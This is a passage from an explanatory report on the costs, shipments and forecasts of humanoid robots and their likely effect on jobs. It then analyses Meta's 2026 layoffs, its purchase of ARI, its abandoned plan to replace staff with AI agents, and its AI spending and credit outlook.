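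The assumption about lifetime is also untested. Live in the Future estimated that Agility had sold about 100 robots, which would have averaged 650 hours each. At that average, few, if any, have run for close to 20,000 hours, though this doesn't mean they wore out. If a purchased Digit lasted 10,000 hours, the cost at human speed would rise from $20 to $31, and at 5,000 hours it would be $53.

Cheaper hardware would remove only part of a robot's hourly cost. Sacra reports that the industry is aiming for prices below $20,000 per robot. If Digit's price fell to $20,000 but the other charges stayed the same, it would still cost $11 an hour, mostly for software and maintenance. Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) projects about $2 an hour for a robot that costs $20,000 to $30,000. Spreading $25,000 over 20,000 hours leaves 75 cents an hour, or $3,000 a year, for everything else. Agility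 plans to charge twelve times that. Roland Berger is a consultancy that advises manufacturers, so its figure is best read as a target.

The sums look worse in China, where most humanoids come from. UBTech sold 1,079 full-size humanoids for $118 million in 2025, or about $109,000 each, according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). Over 20,000 hours at 30 to 50 per cent of human speed, the purchase price alone comes to $11 to $18 per hour of human work. Chinese factory workers cost $4 to $6 an hour, according to a Roland Berger figure cited by Live in the Future. Tam said manufacturers were ordering anyway to keep up with competitors, a motive that justifies only small orders.

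### A robot with ten hours of chores a week

In homes, the difficulty is finding enough work for the robot. The robot maker 1X charges $20,000 for its home humanoid, and Live in the Future calculated an all-in cost of $1.48 an hour. Even with no running costs, the robot would have to work about 13,500 hours for its purchase price to average $1.48 an hour.

The family with ten hours of chores a week has 520 hours of chores a year. At half human speed, the robot would take 1,040 hours to finish them, so it would need 13 years to reach 13,500 running hours. Over a more realistic five years, the purchase price comes to $7.70 per hour of human work. If a remote operator helped for a tenth of the robot's running time at $25 an hour, the cost would rise to $12.70.

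That is still below the $15 an hour that the family would pay to avoid the chores, but the saving is only $1,200 a year, and one expensive repair could use it up. The family would also save that much only if the robot could do all the chores, which no robot can yet. Nor can the family lower the hourly cost by running the robot longer, as a factory can by adding a night shift, because it has only so much housework.

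### What the robots shipped in 2026 are doing

Makers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). Counts differ widely. For the first half of the year, Counterpoint counted over 22,000 and IDC nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one estimate of 19,100 for the world and another of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. The analysts presumably define "humanoid" or "shipment" differently.

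Most of these robots don't do the jobs that the forecasts are about. In Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026), entertainment, research and data production accounted for over 60 per cent of shipments, service and guidance for about 19 per cent, manufacturing for 13 per cent and logistics for 5 per cent. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 4,000 robots.

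"Data production" means using robots to record training data for robots, so part of the industry's demand comes from the industry itself. If Wang is right that recordings of people can replace much of this data, sales of robots for recording it will shrink.

Even a robot in a factory may not be doing regular work. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi described industrial and warehouse use as still mainly experimental, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). UBTech sent more than 1,000 Walker S2 robots to factories in 2025, but *UBTech*, by the research institute MERICS, describes the company's partnerships with large technology companies as limited to pilots and concept tests.

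Hours worked are more informative than shipments. Agility's Digit robots have logged over 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about what 32 people work in a year. Figure's robot ran for 1,250 hours over about ten months at BMW, according to Techstrong's *Bodies Brains LINKED* (2026), or roughly 70 per cent of the hours a full-time worker would work in that time. The logistics company GXO has had a commercial contract with Agility since June 2024, and Digit has moved more than 100,000 containers at GXO's site in Georgia, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). These deployments have paying customers, but there are few of them. Agility's revenue in 2025 was $1.8 million, about what 18 robots would bring in at its planned subscription rate, and its operating loss was $140 million.

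Agility also reports more than $300 million of orders. GeekWire found in the fine print that these come from one unnamed customer's three-year contract for 1,000 robots and depend on Agility reaching milestones. That is about $100,000 per robot per year, so at least one customer seems willing to pay roughly the planned rate if the robot performs as promised.

### The forecasts and who made them

Forecasters expect these numbers to grow enormously. IDC (2026) published its own forecast, Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) relayed one from Morgan Stanley, and Ngo (2026), in *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals*, reported one from RBC Capital Markets. All the forecasters have some interest in the subject:

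| Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Counterpoint | Over 50,000 shipped in 2026 | Sells market research to the industry |
| IDC | Over 510,000 shipped by 2030 | Sells market research to the industry |
| Morgan Stanley | 446,000 a year in China by 2030, in a market worth $15 billion | Serves investors and companies that raise money |
| A McKinsey consultant | 5 million in factories by 2040 | Sells advice to manufacturers |
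| Agility | 800 of its new robots in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035 | Sells the robots and its own shares |
| RBC Capital Markets | A potential market of $9 trillion by 2050 | Serves investors and companies that raise money |

IDC's forecast is less extreme than it looks, because going from 50,000 robots in 2026 to 510,000 in 2030 requires growth of about 79 per cent a year, far below the current rate. But demand from theme parks, shops and laboratories could bring shipments to that level without much effect on manual work.

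Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry will take 72 per cent of installations in 2027. The share for manufacturing and logistics was 18 per cent in the first half of 2026, so it would have to quadruple in little more than a year. Counterpoint's later remarks about pilot projects make that unlikely.

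RBC's figure is the least useful, because a potential market includes everything customers might buy if the product were good enough and cheap enough. Agility's plan is more informative, because the company has every reason to be optimistic. If 25,000 Digits each worked 4,000 hours a year at human speed, they would do the work of 50,000 full-time employees, equal to about 7 per cent of the job openings that Live in the Future counted. Even if Agility, one of the leading American makers, meets its plan, it will have a small effect on the labour market before 2035.

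Investors also seem less sure than the forecasters. Agility expected its merger with a shell company to raise more than $620 million, including $420 million from the shell company's trust. Shareholders withdrew all but $164 million of the trust, according to Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*. Such withdrawals are common in these mergers, so they are only weak evidence of doubt about humanoids.

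### What happens to the workers

Peggy Johnson, Agility's chief executive, says customers want Digit to fill labour shortages. Sacra cites a projected shortfall of 2.1 million American manufacturing workers by 2030. But a shortage depends partly on the wage. If a warehouse can't find people at $20 an hour, it might find them at $25, and a robot lets it avoid paying that. Workers can lose out this way even if no one is laid off.

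The argument is stronger for jobs that people leave within months whatever the pay, and for a night shift that would not otherwise exist. But Agility bases its price on the cost of human labour, which fits the argument poorly. If customers couldn't hire anyone, the robot's value to them would depend on the orders they were losing.

Robots may also create jobs for remote operators, who take over when a robot gets stuck. Suppose ten robots each work at half a person's speed and need help a tenth of the time. Together they do the work of five people and need one operator on average, so they create one job for every five they could replace. A company would need slightly more operators than this, because if the robots get stuck independently, two or more will need help at the same moment about 26 per cent of the time.

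The calculation is very different when an operator has to steer the robot constantly. Many humanoid activities still need people to control the robots' movements while gathering data, according to Briefly's *Humanoid robots step up their game*. If the robot works at half a person's speed, an hour's worth of work takes two hours of an operator's time, or $50 at $25 an hour, before the cost of the robot. That makes commercial sense only if the recordings are valuable or the operator earns much less, probably in another country. Wang's group has already steered a robot in San Diego from Boston, and the same technology would work from Manila. The job may also be temporary, because the operator's corrections are used to train the robot to work without an operator.

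There is hardly any evidence yet on how humanoids affect employment. At the Schaeffler factory, Digit took over the job of a worker, whom the company promoted to supervisor. But Schaeffler plans to use hundreds of humanoids by 2030 and won't need hundreds of supervisors. The McKinsey consultant who forecast 5 million humanoids in factories expected no substantial fall in the manufacturing workforce. At half human speed and 4,000 hours a year, those robots would do the work of 5 million people, so the workforce would avoid a substantial fall only if factories produced a lot more or had great trouble hiring.

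Research on earlier industrial robots provides better evidence, though the findings differ between countries. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied American local labour markets between 1990 and 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of adults in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. In a town of 100,000 adults, 60,000 of them employed, 60 more robots would mean 200 fewer people in work. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found no effect on total employment in Germany between 1994 and 2014, because new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing.

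Those robots were mostly fixed arms that did one job quickly and reliably for many years. A humanoid that works at half speed should displace fewer people, at least until it improves. But the German study also found that factories kept their existing workers, often in different jobs, and hired fewer young people. The promotion at Schaeffler fits that pattern. Layoffs, such as Meta's own staff cuts, are therefore a poor early measure of robots' effect on employment. Employers would probably advertise fewer basket-carrying jobs before they laid people off.

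## The layoffs at Meta and what they have to do with robots

On 20 May 2026, less than three weeks after buying ARI, Meta started to lay off about a tenth of its staff. The company could be replacing workers with robots or moving money from staff to AI, or the timing could be a coincidence. There is good evidence that Meta wanted to move money, but the layoffs can pay for only a small part of its AI spending.

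### From the memo to the layoffs

On 23 April, before it announced the purchase, Meta told its staff in a memo that it would cut roughly 8,000 jobs and leave 6,000 open positions unfilled, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026). Janelle Gale, the chief people officer, said the cuts were meant to make the company more efficient and to "offset the other investments we're making". A Meta spokesperson confirmed the report to NPR, whose story OPB published as *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

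Six days later, in its first-quarter results, Meta (2026) raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Capital spending pays for long-lasting assets, which at Meta are mostly data centres and the computers in them. Meta's explanations for the increase were unrelated to robots. It attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and partly to data centres for future years, and Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that the company had "continued to underestimate our compute needs", as Fortune (2026) reported.

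Meta bought ARI on 1 May. Quartz also described the higher spending forecast and the coming layoffs in its report of the purchase, and wrote that Meta was shifting resources "to these new priorities". Gale did not mention robots in the lines that reporters quoted, and "other investments" could cover almost anything Meta was spending money on, though a reader of the Quartz report could easily think the layoffs were paying for robots.

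### Who lost their jobs

The layoffs affected engineering and product teams most, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta First Asked Employees to Work From Home*, which cites Bloomberg. Meta told employees to work from home and notified them early in the morning, local time. Laid-off employees were due 16 weeks of base pay, plus two weeks for each year at the company, according to VCPost (2026).

It is unclear whether anyone in Meta Robotics Studio was among them, because Meta does not appear to have published a breakdown by division. In January it had separately cut more than 1,000 jobs in Reality Labs, the division that probably includes the Studio, but those cuts were mainly part of a move away from virtual reality.

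Meta's workforce shrank by more than the announced 10 per cent. The company had 77,986 employees at the end of March. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported 75,472 at the end of June, but this included about 8,000 people who had been told to leave. Without them, the total was about 67,500, or 13 per cent fewer than in March. The additional fall of about 2,500 is consistent with Meta not replacing people who resigned.

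When Meta announced the cuts, The Next Web (2026) reported that the company planned another round in the second half of the year. But in May Mark Zuckerberg said he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026, and there do not appear to have been any since.

### Replacing workers with software

There is no sign that robots are doing these workers' jobs, or that Meta planned for them to. Engineers and product managers work mostly on computers, so a robot with better hands would not replace them. Meta has tested robots on physical work in its data centres, but they were slow and needed supervision. ARI had no known product, and Meta and Fourier probably hadn't started building their prototype humanoid when Gale sent the memo.

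There is good evidence that Meta wanted to replace some of its staff with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer. In *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), Reuters described internal documents about the plan, called Project OT. The plan came out of a retreat that Zuckerberg held in Hawaii in January, according to The News International's *Meta's secret plan to cut 60% of some teams with AI* (2026). Executives considered shrinking some teams by up to 60 per cent. Small, "talent-dense" teams would manage agents that did much of the daily work with little human oversight.

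The plan did not last long. Employees rebelled and the productivity gains were disappointing, according to *How Meta's Plan To Replace Workers With AI Agents Fell Apart* (2026), Slashdot's summary of the Reuters investigation. Stan (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* that Meta then cancelled the second round of layoffs because the agents had not done as well as it hoped.

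Meta did want to replace workers with AI, and this may have influenced how many people it laid off in May. But that doesn't show that the agents took over the work. If they had successfully replaced 8,000 people, Meta would have had a strong reason to go ahead with the second round of layoffs. Some of the work presumably went to the remaining employees, and some of it probably stopped.

Meta overestimated how quickly agents could automate office work, which is also a reason to doubt that robots will replace many workers soon. Office work is in some ways easier to automate than physical work, since computers already record much of it and people can undo many mistakes.

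### How much money the layoffs save

The claim that Meta is moving money from staff to AI needs evidence of both its intentions and the amounts. Gale's memo is good evidence of the intention, because she wrote that the layoffs would help offset other investments. In its fourth-quarter results in January, Meta had also said that its capital spending would grow to support MSL and its core business (Meta, 2026).

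Meta has not published how much the layoffs save, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. It recorded $1.18 billion of severance costs, or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people laid off. If they had worked there for five years on average, the terms VCPost reported would give them 26 weeks of pay, which implies about $295,000 a year each. This rounds to $300,000 for pay and benefits, but it assumes the five-year average and the same terms in every country, and the severance costs may include benefits.

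Employees also receive shares. Meta's share-based pay in the first half of the year came to about $350,000 per employee at a yearly rate. A small number of very highly paid AI researchers raise this average, so it is probably too high for most of the people who left. The estimated savings are:

| Jobs | Yearly saving, pay and benefits | Yearly saving, with shares | Share of $140 billion in capital spending |
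|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 layoffs | $2.4 billion | $5.2 billion | 2 to 4% |
| 8,000 layoffs and 6,000 unfilled positions | $4.2 billion | $9.1 billion | 3 to 7% |

Even at the highest estimate, the saving would cover only about three and a half weeks of capital spending. The saving in 2026 is smaller because most of the 8,000 employees were due to leave the headcount between July and September. If Meta stopped paying them at the end of July, it would save about $1 billion in pay and benefits by December, less than it spent on severance.

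Meta is funding far more of its AI programme by halting share buybacks and borrowing than by laying off workers. It spent $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. It also borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter.

Some of the money also went to other employees. Share-based pay was $2.8 billion higher in the second quarter than a year earlier, although headcount had fallen slightly. The increase in that one quarter was larger than the estimated yearly saving in pay and benefits from the layoffs. In April, just after announcing the layoffs, Meta did not lower its forecast for total expenses. It may have already included the savings in the earlier forecast, or it may have been spending them on something else.

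Meta is therefore moving money from some of its staff to AI, as long as "AI" includes the people who build it. But the layoffs were too small to be the main source of money for its AI spending.

### ARI and the 8,000

The purchase of ARI was tiny compared with the layoffs. Meta laid off about 400 people for each of the 20 or so who came from ARI. If Meta paid each of ARI's people $5 million a year, a deliberately high guess, the team would cost $100 million a year, or about 4 per cent of the lowest estimate of the savings.

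The purchase price was probably small by Meta's standards too. Meta paid $101 million in cash for all its acquisitions of businesses and intangible assets in the second quarter, so it cannot have paid more than that in cash for ARI that quarter. It was spending $101 million on data centres and equipment about every seven hours. Meta may also have paid in shares, or promised later payments to keep the team from leaving, so the full price could be higher.

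The layoffs and the purchase of ARI probably did not cause each other. Meta had $81 billion in cash and securities at the end of March and could have bought ARI without dismissing anyone. It would almost certainly have made the layoffs even if it had not bought ARI, because executives had been considering much deeper cuts since January.

However, the timing was not pure coincidence, because the layoffs and the purchase both fit Zuckerberg's decision to put AI ahead of nearly everything else. ARI's team also joined MSL, the division that Meta had named as a reason for its higher spending. A document listing robotics among the investments the layoffs had to offset would show a closer connection, but none appears to be public.

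### Employees and investors

Employees seem to have been unhappy about the layoffs and the plans behind them. Klaric (2026), in *The Pulse*, wrote that Zuckerberg's change of mind had left Meta with low morale and a "mercenary" culture, in which people presumably stay for the money rather than out of loyalty.

Investors worried more about the spending. They "flinched" at the higher forecast in April (Gerut, 2026, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast*), although Meta had announced the layoffs only six days earlier. In July Meta reported second-quarter free cash flow of $784 million, which is the money left after operating costs and capital spending. That was 91 per cent less than a year earlier, and the shares fell 10 per cent in extended trading (Paul and Singh, *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending*). Meta narrowed its capital spending forecast to $130–145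 billion on the same day.

In October Meta changed the forecast to $135–145 billion, and its free cash flow turned negative, at minus $2.1 billion for the third quarter. This time the shares rose by more than 5 per cent after hours because investors focused on growing revenue and new AI products, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). "Our investments are paying off," Zuckerberg said.

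The credit-rating agency S&P was less convinced, and on 30 October it changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative, though it kept the rating at AA-, the fourth-highest. A negative outlook means that S&P may lower the rating within two years (IANS, *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns*, 2026).

S&P was concerned about Meta's leverage, which is its debt, including commitments to lease data centres, divided by its yearly earnings. The ratio was about 0.1 in 2025. S&P expects it to pass 1.0, the limit for Meta's current rating, as early as 2027, and to reach 1.3 by 2028 (Rijo, 2026, *Meta faces S&P downgrade as 2027 AI capex forecast tops $225bn*). S&P also forecasts that Meta's capital spending will rise to more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028 (Estrada, 2026, *S&P's negative outlook on Meta underscores the risks of the AI spending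 boom*).

Reports of S&P's cash forecast for 2026 differ. Estrada gives a deficit of $22 billion in 2026, $71 billion in 2027 and $39 billion in 2028. *S&P Global revises Meta's outlook to 'negative' on AI spending* (2026), a Reuters story in Tuoi Tre News, also gives $71 billion for 2027 but gives $39 billion for 2026. Estrada's 2026 figure is more plausible because Meta, by its own measure, still had a surplus of about $11 billion for the first nine months. Reuters may have used the 2028 figure by mistake.

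More layoffs could not close a gap of $71 billion. If each of the roughly 67,500 remaining employees costs Meta $650,000 a year, including shares, dismissing all of them would save about $44 billion a year, less than half of it in cash.

S&P also doubted that Meta could earn as much from its AI spending as its competitors, which can rent their computers to other companies. Meta depends more on better advertising and on new products such as Muse. "We respectfully disagree," a Meta spokesperson told Reuters, and the company told Fortune that the investments were already increasing engagement and improving returns for businesses. In August S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 for each of the six largest companies building AI data centres, not just Meta.

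Meta plans to raise much of the money by selling $97.5 billion of new shares. The shares will carry no votes, which protects Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta also said in October that it would move some investment out of Reality Labs.

That decision could affect robots more than the May layoffs did. Reality Labs still expects to lose $18–19 billion in 2026, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). The savings will probably come mostly from virtual reality, since Zuckerberg has said Meta will release new headsets only when it has a major breakthrough. But the Studio's humanoids also cost money and have no sales. If Meta needed to save more, it could cut the Studio's budget while keeping ARI's team in MSL, which would leave the team with fewer robots to work on.
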